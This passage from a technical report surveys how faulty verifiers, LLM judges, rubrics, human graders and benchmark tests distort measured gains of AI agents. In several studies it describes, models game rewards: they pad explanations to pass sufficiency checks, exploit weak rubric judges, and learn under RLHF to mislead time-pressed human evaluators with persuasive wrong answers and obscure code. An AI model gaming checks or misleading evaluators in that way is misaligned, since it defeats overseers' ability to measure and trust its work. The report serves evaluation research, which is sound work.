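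Copies of the model trained for 150 steps against different faulty verifiers while the exact verifier scored every attempt in the background. All copies started with a true score of 0.73. The table shows the first run for each verifier. The middle column comes from checks during training, and the last column comes from 96 tasks under rules the model had never trained on.

| Training verifier | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
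|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Missing one access rule | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Each fact misread 15% of the time | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Checks only that no relevant fact is missing | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the named facts are sufficient | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Four verifiers gave their models a perfect score, but those models' true scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. The verifier with the missing rule gave a low score to one of the best models. A second run with the exact verifier ended at 0.91, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

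The last two verifiers in the table ignored irrelevant facts, and their models learned to name more of them. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On the held-out tasks, the model's true score had fallen to 0.67, but that verifier gave it 0.94. This is more serious than Case B, where the agent stayed the same.

The language-model judge also scored the untrained model too high, at 0.88 instead of 0.73. But it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this kind of training mostly uses the ranking. A verifier can therefore work well for training even when its scores are much too high. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency check and 50% for the check on the decision alone.

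Training with the sufficiency check also harmed the model in a second implementation, but less than in the first. In all ten further runs, the model ended below one trained on the exact verifier, and in seven of them the gap was more than two standard errors. The loss was 2 to 10 points, compared with 22 originally, and tests of several likely explanations did not account for why it was smaller.

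### The leaky programming tests

The strongest evidence that training can leave a verifier's faults largely unexploited comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks from a programming benchmark. One copy trained against the benchmark's ordinary tests, which average about three per task and accept some wrong programs. The other trained against a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

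The copy trained on the ordinary tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other copy, mainly because the ordinary tests are easier to pass. On held-out tasks, scored by the larger test set, it finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind. Both figures compare one trained copy with the other, so neither measures how much a copy improved through training. Both copies improved by between 2.3 and 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

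Zhang also found little sign that the model learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of accepted programs that failed the larger test set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share did not grow in two other model families either, even when Zhang trained new copies for 800 steps. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. In an audit of all 2,821 accepted programs from the main experiment that failed the larger set, about 48% were actually wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

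However, the false acceptance rate can change even when the share of wrong programs among accepted ones stays flat. Suppose the verifier accepts all correct programs, acceptance rises from 50% to 60% of attempts, and 15% of accepted programs are wrong throughout. The true success rate then rises from 42.5% to 51%. The false acceptance rate rises from 13% to 18%, because the verifier accepts more wrong programs while the total number of wrong programs falls. The measured gain is 10 points and the true gain is 8.5, so the score overstates the gain by about 18%. If only half of the accepted programs counted as wrong are really wrong, as in Zhang's audit, the overstatement is about 8%. That is small, but using raw scores rests on the assumption that they understate gains.

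### Rubrics and human evaluators

For open-ended work, a verifier often checks a response against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

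Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of rubric items newly credited by the training judge that all three other judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. The medical result was similar for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

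This measure could rise even if the judge's error rates stayed fixed, because a model that stops improving earns fewer new credits it deserves. The scores are clearer evidence, since the weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

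People can be misled in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for work that people are likely to approve, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired people to judge the model's work, allowing three minutes for each answer to a reading question and ten minutes for each program. They did not tell the judges whether the work came from the model before or after training.

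| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | – | 18.3 points higher | 14.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so they are real examples of Case B. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false acceptance can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. After training, the model's arguments for its wrong answers were more persuasive, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

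### Why the results differ

The first difference is whether one behaviour works on many tasks. A trigger word worked on every sum, and naming extra facts worked on every access decision, so each success reinforced the same behaviour. Gaps in programming tests vary from task to task. In the largest group of recurring errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. Learning from one gap would do little to help a model pass the next task's tests, which probably explains why its error share stayed flat.

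The effect of training also depends on whether honest work earns the same reward. When a group of attempts contains both correct programs and accepted wrong ones, training raises the probability of both equally. In Zhang's experiment, the accepted programs were all wrong in only about 12% of the groups that had any. A model that rarely finds the right answer is more likely to learn to pad its explanations or argue persuasively.

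The length of training is a third factor. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short run can therefore end before exploitation starts. Zhang's runs with weak programming tests lasted 800 steps, so they are less likely to have ended too early, but the models had little more than a billion parameters.

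All of these experiments used short tasks. As of September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found no study that trained agents on long tasks and measured how the verifier's errors affected them. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. It is still unknown how quickly false acceptances grow for a large agent that works over many steps.

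### A second verifier that training never uses

Developers often guard against exploitation by scoring the agent with a verifier that played no part in training. This works only as far as the two verifiers accept different mistakes. Let a be the second verifier's acceptance rate on wrong attempts that the training verifier accepts, and b its acceptance rate on wrong attempts that the training verifier rejects. In Case B, training moves a tenth of all wrong attempts from the rejected group to the accepted one. Wrong attempts make up 60% of the total, so the second verifier shows a false gain of

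0.60 × 0.10 × (a − b), or 6(a − b) points.

The false gain disappears if the two verifiers err independently, because a then equals b, but all six points of it remain if they accept exactly the same mistakes. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the second verifier would still show a false gain of 3.6 points. A developer can estimate a and b before training by asking experts to identify a sample of the old agent's wrong attempts and running both verifiers on it. The estimate is too optimistic if training leads to new kinds of mistake that both verifiers accept.

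The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were such a second check, since training never used their verdicts. The reward came from models that imitated other people's judgements, or from two simple tests chosen to resemble the way these evaluators checked programs. Both kinds of reward shared the evaluators' weaknesses, so what the model learned to do for reward also misled the evaluators. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result with AI judges, in which models trained against one reasoning judge also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference.

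Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed the weak judge's mistakes. The strong judge made mistakes about a seventh as often, but they were of the same types and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit for half-met requirements and for claims that a response only implied. The panel also used the same rubrics as the training judges, so it could not detect what the rubrics left out. When frontier judges compared whole responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts.

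A second verifier is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. Hidden tests of different behaviour are a better check on a test suite than a judge that reads the same code, and even judges from different companies share many errors. Developers should also avoid using the second verifier to choose among dozens of versions of the agent. The highest-scoring version is more likely than the others to have benefited from that verifier's mistakes, even if its verdicts were never used in training.

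### Measuring the change in a given training run

Training logs alone cannot show whether training has changed a verifier's error rates. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside information about correctness, the complete record of prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters looks the same whether all the accepted work is correct or some of it is wrong. They also trained a small language model against a verifier deliberately designed to check only part of each answer. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct each update, the share of correct responses rose to 95.2%.

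Some signals in the logs can still serve as a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to its responses with and without the rubric as input. Within each training run, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Moya and colleagues' proof allows for such patterns, but it means that nobody can rely on them for a new verifier without checking some work directly.

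Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the model's own work at the start and end of training. The developer would save the agent before and after training, run both versions on the same tasks, and have graders use a better standard to check a random sample of each version's attempts, without seeing which version made an attempt or whether the verifier accepted it. The sample must include rejected attempts, because graders who saw only accepted ones could find a constant share of mistakes while the false acceptance rate rose, as in the example based on Zhang's results.

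Detecting a rise in the false acceptance rate from 0.20 to 0.30, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, takes about 290 wrong attempts per version. If 60% of attempts are wrong, that means grading about 480 attempts from each version. Detecting a rise as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on reading questions would take only about 65 wrong attempts per version. The sample should cover both training tasks and new ones, because an agent may have learned to exploit gaps in particular tests that other tests don't have. Grading attempts from a few intermediate versions would also help, since the false acceptance rate in the arithmetic experiment had risen to almost 1 after a tenth of the training.

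This comparison shows whether the error rates changed, which is all a developer needs to interpret the gain. An agent's mistakes may become harder to detect simply because the agent has become more capable. To find out whether the faulty reward caused the change, the developer would also have to train a second copy of the agent on a better verifier, as Zhang did.

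## Do a verifier's error rates carry over from one agent to another?

A verifier's error rates might differ between two agents even if neither was trained on its verdicts. Successive versions of an agent often run on different language models, and two companies' agents may have little in common.

In medicine, a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of patients. For example, a test that detects advanced cancers better than early ones is less sensitive in a screening programme, where more of the cancers are early, than in a hospital. Li applies this idea to AI judges, citing papers on the medical problem by Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) and Leeflang and colleagues (2013).

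### Web agents and long attempts

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites by agents built on four language models. An expert reviewed each attempt and recorded whether it succeeded, so researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the expert's.

Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of three of these judges. On the shortest third of attempts, the judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successes. On the longest third, they accepted 18%, 36% and 48%. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they warn that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop. If an agent's successes shifted from 80% short and 20% long to 60% short and 40% long, the GPT-4o judge's sensitivity would fall from 0.78 to 0.68. In the same analysis, correcting one agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents gave results that ranged from 9.7 points too high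 to 18.6 points too low.

Li used 1,106 of the attempts to compare how often 15 automatic evaluators accepted different agents' failures on the same tasks. All 15 accepted failures by the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often than other agents' failures (by 6.7 points on average), and failures by the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often (by 5.0 points). With only four agents, a link between an agent's strength and false acceptance could be due to chance.

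*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that Claude ranked first on this benchmark when experts labelled the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The paper also reports evidence that calibration can carry over between agents. In all eight tests, using data from the other agents to convert a verifier's verdicts into probabilities of success improved predictions for the agent left out.

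Those tests used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which adds little penalty for small errors. Suppose 70% of accepted attempts are correct. Treating every acceptance as a certain success gives a score of 0.30. Predicting 60% gives a better score of 0.22, despite being ten points too low. Calibration can therefore improve predictions for single attempts and still leave the estimate of an agent's success rate several points off, which matters when the gain is only a few points.

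### False acceptance among 35 coding agents

The closest test of this question is Li's September 2026 study. Li took 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work through a command line. For 250 tasks, three judges read the issue and the agent's patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. They could not run the code or see the tests. Li treated the benchmark's test results as the truth, so a "failed" patch here is one that failed the tests.

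| Judge | False acceptance, median agent | False acceptance, range across agents | False rejection, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Some of these ranges are based on few failed patches, and strong agents tend to fail on harder tasks than weak ones. Li therefore compared failures on the same task, and the difference remained. The judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The correlation between an agent's success rate and its false acceptance rate was between 0.76 and 0.87, depending on the judge. The judges also accepted a larger share of the stronger agents' successful patches, but the false acceptance rate rose more, so J was lower for stronger agents.

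Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands. The judges accepted failures from the four strongest configurations 18 to 28 percentage points more often than failures from the four weakest. This follow-up used the same 250 tasks, so it does not show whether the pattern holds on other tasks.

The cause is unknown. It is probably not that stronger agents describe their work more persuasively, because the judges in the main study saw only patches. In a randomised experiment with 21 of the agents, Li added the agent's closing message to what the judges read. False acceptance changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, none distinguishable from zero.

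A developer also can't predict from task difficulty which agent a judge will favour, because the effect of difficulty differed between two benchmarks. On AgentRewardBench, judges accepted failed attempts more often on tasks that other agents had solved. Li expected the same on SWE-bench but found the opposite.

### What happened to version comparisons

Before collecting verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. All three judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order. Their rank correlations with the tests were 0.71 to 0.79, which corresponds to getting the order wrong in about 10 to 15% of all pairs.

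According to the tests, the newer version in each pair solved an average of about 6 percentage points more tasks than the older one. If the judges' error rates had been the same for both versions, the judges would have understated this gain by about 4 points because of shrinkage. But the error rates changed between versions, and this change (the differential term) added 6.8 points, so the judges overstated the average gain by 2.8 points. The differential term was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%), compared with about 1% in simulations where the judges' errors depended on the task and outcome but not on the agent.

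In eight comparisons, a judge's 95% interval showed an improvement while the interval from the tests included zero. Five of the eight involve two upgrades. All three judges estimated the gain from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5 at 10 to 16 points, while the tests' estimate was 4.0 points (−1.2 to 8.9). GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol estimated gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points from a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the tests' estimate was −0.4 (−5.2 to 4.4). Some of the eight may still be real improvements, because the tests' estimate was positive in six of them.

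Other results are more favourable to the judges. Across the 60 comparisons, no judge showed a significant decline where the tests showed a significant gain. Judge and tests led to different decisions in 11 comparisons (18%), including the eight above. In the other three, the judge missed an improvement. Simulated judges with no agent-specific error disagreed with the tests more often, in about 33% of comparisons.

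That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because a low rate of disagreement is compatible with large changes in the error rates. A judge with steady error rates shrinks every measured gain and so misses many real ones. If the judge is more lenient towards stronger agents, the measured gain goes back up when the new version really is stronger, which helps the judge detect it. But the same leniency can make a small or uncertain gain look clear.

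### Reusing the old version's error rates

Li also measured each judge's error rates on the old version and used them to correct the new version's score. This correction raised the average error in the measured gain from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

| Judge | Average error, raw scores (points) | Average error, reused error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 | 20.3 |
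| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 | 16.5 |

The errors grew so much because the correction divides the differential term by J, and the judges' median J was 0.19 to 0.38 on these pairs. At those values, a differential term of 6 points becomes an error of 16 to 32 points. The correction also enlarges sampling noise, but this explains only part of the increase. In Li's simulations of judges with no agent-specific error, reusing the error rates multiplied the average error by 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

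How much reuse raises the error depends on the judge and the task. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it finished. On the tasks that all four judges completed, reuse raised its average error only from 3.5 points to 5.2. On AgentRewardBench, the average error rose from 4.3 points to 6.7.

Li worked alone, with substantial help from GPT-6 Sol, which was also one of the judges. The data and code are private, so nobody else can yet check the calculations. The study is observational, and the agents' models, settings and release dates varied together, so it can't show that making an agent more capable causes a judge to accept more of its failures. All three judges only read patches, so the results may not apply to test suites, answer matchers or judges that can run code.

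The tests are sometimes wrong. If they fail correct patches from strong agents more often than from weak ones, a judge that accepts those patches will look lenient when it is right. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. It disputed 23% of the test results, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Test errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no person has reviewed the patches.

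### Why a judge helps less with a difference

Li simulated the alternative of regrading a random sample. A developer would obtain the true outcome for both versions on 80 tasks, then use the judge's verdicts on all the tasks to make the estimate more precise. Adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the average 95% interval for the gain from 14.9 points to 14.2, or by about 5%. On AgentRewardBench, they narrowed it by 13%.

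A judge saves less here than when a developer estimates one agent's success rate, because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their outcomes differ contribute to the gain, but the judge can make mistakes on any task. Suppose two versions attempt 1,000 tasks. Both succeed on 400, both fail on 400, and exactly one succeeds on the remaining 200. If the running example's verifier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.20, errs independently on each attempt, it will give the two versions different verdicts on about 200 of the 800 tasks where they had the same outcome, which is about as many as the tasks where their outcomes differed.

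Li derives a formula for the loss. If the judge makes each label worth 1 + g labels for estimating one agent's success rate, then for a difference each label is worth

1 + g·(1 − r)/(1 − e),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes across tasks and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for both versions and that their outcomes vary about equally. In the running example before training, g is 0.9. With r = 0.6 and e = 0, each label would be worth about 1.4 labels for measuring a gain, instead of 1.9 for measuring a single score. The judge recovers some of the loss if it tends to make the same mistake on both versions' attempts at a task, because those mistakes cancel.

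In Li's version pairs, r was 0.61 and the judges were already weak. Each label was worth 1.13 labels for estimating one version's score and 1.08 for estimating the difference between the two versions.

Confirming a small gain between similar versions requires true outcomes on many tasks, with or without a judge. Suppose two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. Li calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain on future tasks, an evaluator needs true outcomes for both versions on about 780 tasks without a judge, or about 610 with a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench. Both numbers exceed the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

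### Customer-service agents

Li did find one significant reversal, on a different benchmark. τ-bench simulates customers who ask an agent to change orders or bookings, and it counts an attempt as successful if the database ends in the right state. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

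Much of the reversal seems to come from Claude's habit of using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids. Claude did this in every conversation, and GPT-4o did it in fewer than half of its successful ones. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Li's prompt told the judge to check that the agent followed the policy, so these rejections may be right by that standard. They count as errors only because the benchmark ignores the rule. Someone who measured the judge's error rates only on GPT-4o would not have seen these rejections.

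*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied 25 agent configurations from six providers on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A judge scored each conversation from 1 to 7, and the agents' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates on the benchmark. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the judge gave the worse one a higher average score in fewer than 1% of pairs. When they differed by less than 10 points, it did so in 31% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

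Some of that 31% must come from noise in the success rates. For most agents, the success rate had a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so the benchmark could easily have put two similar agents in the wrong order. Other mistakes are harder to explain by chance. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked three OpenAI configurations first, second and third, while the benchmark ranked them third, seventh and ninth. A judge from OpenAI also ranked these three highest, so choosing a judge from another company would not have corrected this.

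Averaging four judges left the error rate on close pairs at 31%, because the judges tended to misorder the same pairs. When the judge declined to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise, the error rate fell to about 15%, but the judge ranked fewer than half of the close pairs. Bodhwani and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity for each agent, so their study doesn't show how much of the error on close pairs is differential. They also found that recalibration did not transfer to new data, but their method reweighted types of simulated customer rather than reusing error rates.

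### Judges that accept too readily

Many judges accept most of the attempts they grade. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They gave 12 models screenshots and records of the agent's actions from about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks, and asked them to judge the attempts. They tested two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The models accepted 80 to 96% of successful attempts but also 22 to 66% of failed ones. Showing the judge the benchmark's own grading criteria or taking a majority vote of several sampled judgments helped only a little.

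Andrade and colleagues report that judges' bias towards acceptance is worse for weaker judges and for attempts by stronger agents, and that it grows with the gap in ability between the two. A constant bias would only shrink a measured gain, but if the bias grows in this way, false acceptance will rise with each version when a developer improves the agent and keeps the same judge. This fits Li's results. The evidence that the gap affects the bias is less clear than the evidence that the bias exists. One judge accepted 53% of failures by a web agent that succeeded 47% of the time, and 37% of failures by a desktop agent that succeeded 22% of the time, but the tasks differed as well as the agents. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, the judge that did worst when it attempted the tasks itself was among the best at ranking other agents.

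Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by asking the judge to describe what success would look like before showing it the full attempt. The false acceptance rate fell from 22% to 13% for GPT-5 and from 45% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that error rates can carry over. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and judge one another's feedback. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid comments and rejected less than 25% of invalid ones. People had graded the feedback from six of the models. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model, estimated those rates using the human grades for five of the six models, and predicted the share of the sixth model's comments that were valid. When each of the six was held out in turn, the predictions were off by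 an average of 1.2 percentage points.

The six models were very similar, though. For five of them, between 92.8% and 95.4% of comments were valid, and for the sixth, 86.5% were. Predicting each model's rate from the average of the other five would have missed by 2.3 points. The judges' verdicts therefore added information, and assuming steady error rates did little harm. It is harder to say whether that assumption would hold between a weak agent and a much stronger one, and Li's agents ranged from 20% to 78%.

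### Checking a planned comparison

Developers can't determine from published results whether a verifier's error rates will carry over between two particular agents. They have to measure both rates on a random sample of each agent's attempts, as they would to check whether training has changed the rates.

A developer making a single comparison may as well use the labels to estimate the gain directly instead of checking whether the error rates match. Suppose each agent fails half of its tasks, the judge accepts half of the failures, and the developer grades 200 attempts from each agent. The 95% margin of error on the change in the false acceptance rate is then about 14 points, which amounts to 7 points in the score. With a J of 0.4, a correction based on the old error rates would increase this to 17 points. If the agents' outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks, the same labels give a direct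 estimate of the gain with a margin of about 6 points.

The check makes more sense for a team that expects to compare many versions with the same verifier. The team could grade samples from several past versions, including the weakest and the strongest, and see whether the error rates vary with the agents' success rates or the length of their attempts. It would need to decide beforehand how much variation in the error rates it could tolerate. If the agents fail half of their tasks and J is 0.7, a three-point change in false acceptance shifts a corrected gain by about two points. That shift is harmless if the team is looking for a 15-point gain, but not if it is looking for a three-point gain. Even if the error rates for past versions stay within the team's limit, a new version that uses a different model or makes much longer attempts would need its own sample.

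## Is the better standard itself right?

Regrading a random sample removes the verifier's errors from an estimated gain but adds any errors the grader makes. Even a careful grader can answer the wrong question, for example by checking whether a patch passes more tests when the developer wants to know whether it is ready to use. Some work also has no single right verdict, so two graders can disagree without either being wrong.

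### How label errors reach the estimate

Suppose an expert accepts a share s of correct attempts and a share a of incorrect ones. As Choi and colleagues show, the share of attempts that the expert marks correct is

r = s·θ + a(1 − θ).

This is the verifier's formula with an expert in the verifier's place. In the difference estimator the verifier's score cancels out, so the estimate settles on r, not θ. The resulting bias is

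r − θ = a(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

In Case A, where the true success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.55, an expert with s = 0.95 and a = 0.05 would mark 41% of attempts correct before training and 54.5% after. The estimated gain would be 13.5 points instead of 15. More labels would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward 15. Dividing by s − a = 0.90 recovers the 15 points.

The same labels inflate the estimated gain if the developer uses them to calibrate the verifier on the old agent and then reuses the error rates. The expert's mistakes make the verifier look worse than it is. If the expert and the verifier err independently, the verifier's J appears to be about 0.625 instead of 0.70, and dividing the apparent gain of 10.5 points by 0.625 gives 16.8 points instead of 15.

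The new agent can fool experts too. If *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in Case B, regrading shows a three-point gain when there is none. The time-pressed evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were fooled far more than that.

To correct for the expert's errors, the developer needs a set of attempts that a more reliable process, such as a panel, has also graded. If that set had 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts, the margin of error on the new agent's success rate would be at least about 5 points, no matter how many attempts the expert graded.

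### How often experts agree

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from patches that maintainers, the people in charge of a software project, had merged into their code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed 47 of these human-written patches to current maintainers without saying who wrote them. The maintainers accepted about 68%, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

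Not every rejection was a mistake. Standards may have changed since the original merge, and the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many disagreements were probably over minor fixes.

METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency, so an agent whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a = 0, which assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accepted 10% of such patches, the adjusted score would be 41%.

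Answer keys contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite reports that 11% of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical solutions. In a sample of questions that required turning text into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

### Stronger tests

SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed each issue. OpenAI points out that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions. They can also be too weak.

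*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write extra tests, and flagged a task whenever an agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently on them. Two researchers then reviewed the flagged cases. In one case, the task was to make a plotting library fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both variables, so it accepted a patch that raised an error when values were missing from just one.

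UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. Faults in the program that reads the test logs had let through more, bringing the total to 169 wrongly accepted patches. Counting these patches as failures changed the ranks of 11 of 45 agents and erased the leader's 0.8-point lead.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively. They generated tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 agents that had previously passed. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four leading agents solved under each set of tests.

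| Agent | Original tests | *UTBoost* tests | *SWE-ABS* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 62.2 |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 61.2 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 | 63.8 |

The first agent leads the second by 1.4 points on the original tests and trails it by 3.2 points on the *SWE-ABS* tests. If the stricter tests are right, differential error in the original tests was enough to reverse the agents' order.

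The stricter tests may themselves be wrong in some cases. *SWE-ABS* uses language models to loosen tests that are tied too closely to the developers' own solution, but any such tests that the models miss will reject valid alternatives. In Zhang's audit of short programs, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set were actually wrong. If the same were true here, the top agent's score would be about 70%, not 62%. Model-written tests can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the developers' own patch.

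A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently, but judged only 28.6% of those, or about 8% of all passing patches, to be certainly incorrect. Many of the others were similar implementations that differed in some details.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. It defines flawed tasks as those that are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve, so the estimate may miss solvable tasks whose tests accept wrong patches. The risk of accepting a wrong patch is greater if an agent has learned to look for ones that pass. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

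### Working code and mergeable code

A maintainer may reject a patch even if it fixes the issue. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Even after adjustment for inconsistency in the reviews, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the passing patches. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates.

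Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others were merely badly written. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review.

Two successive upgrades in METR's data show that the size of a gain depends heavily on the target. The upgrade from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the number of passing patches from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because much of the improvement was in patches that now failed only on code quality. The next upgrade, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, added only three passing patches, but it mainly improved code quality and accounted for most of the increase in patches that maintainers would merge.

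There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is widening. Over the whole period, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference drops to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

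In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. The program prints what it should, so a test of its output would pass. The solution fails a blocker because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else.

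Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 7 points to 17. Version 2.0 also uses different tasks, so its stricter criteria may explain only part of these changes.

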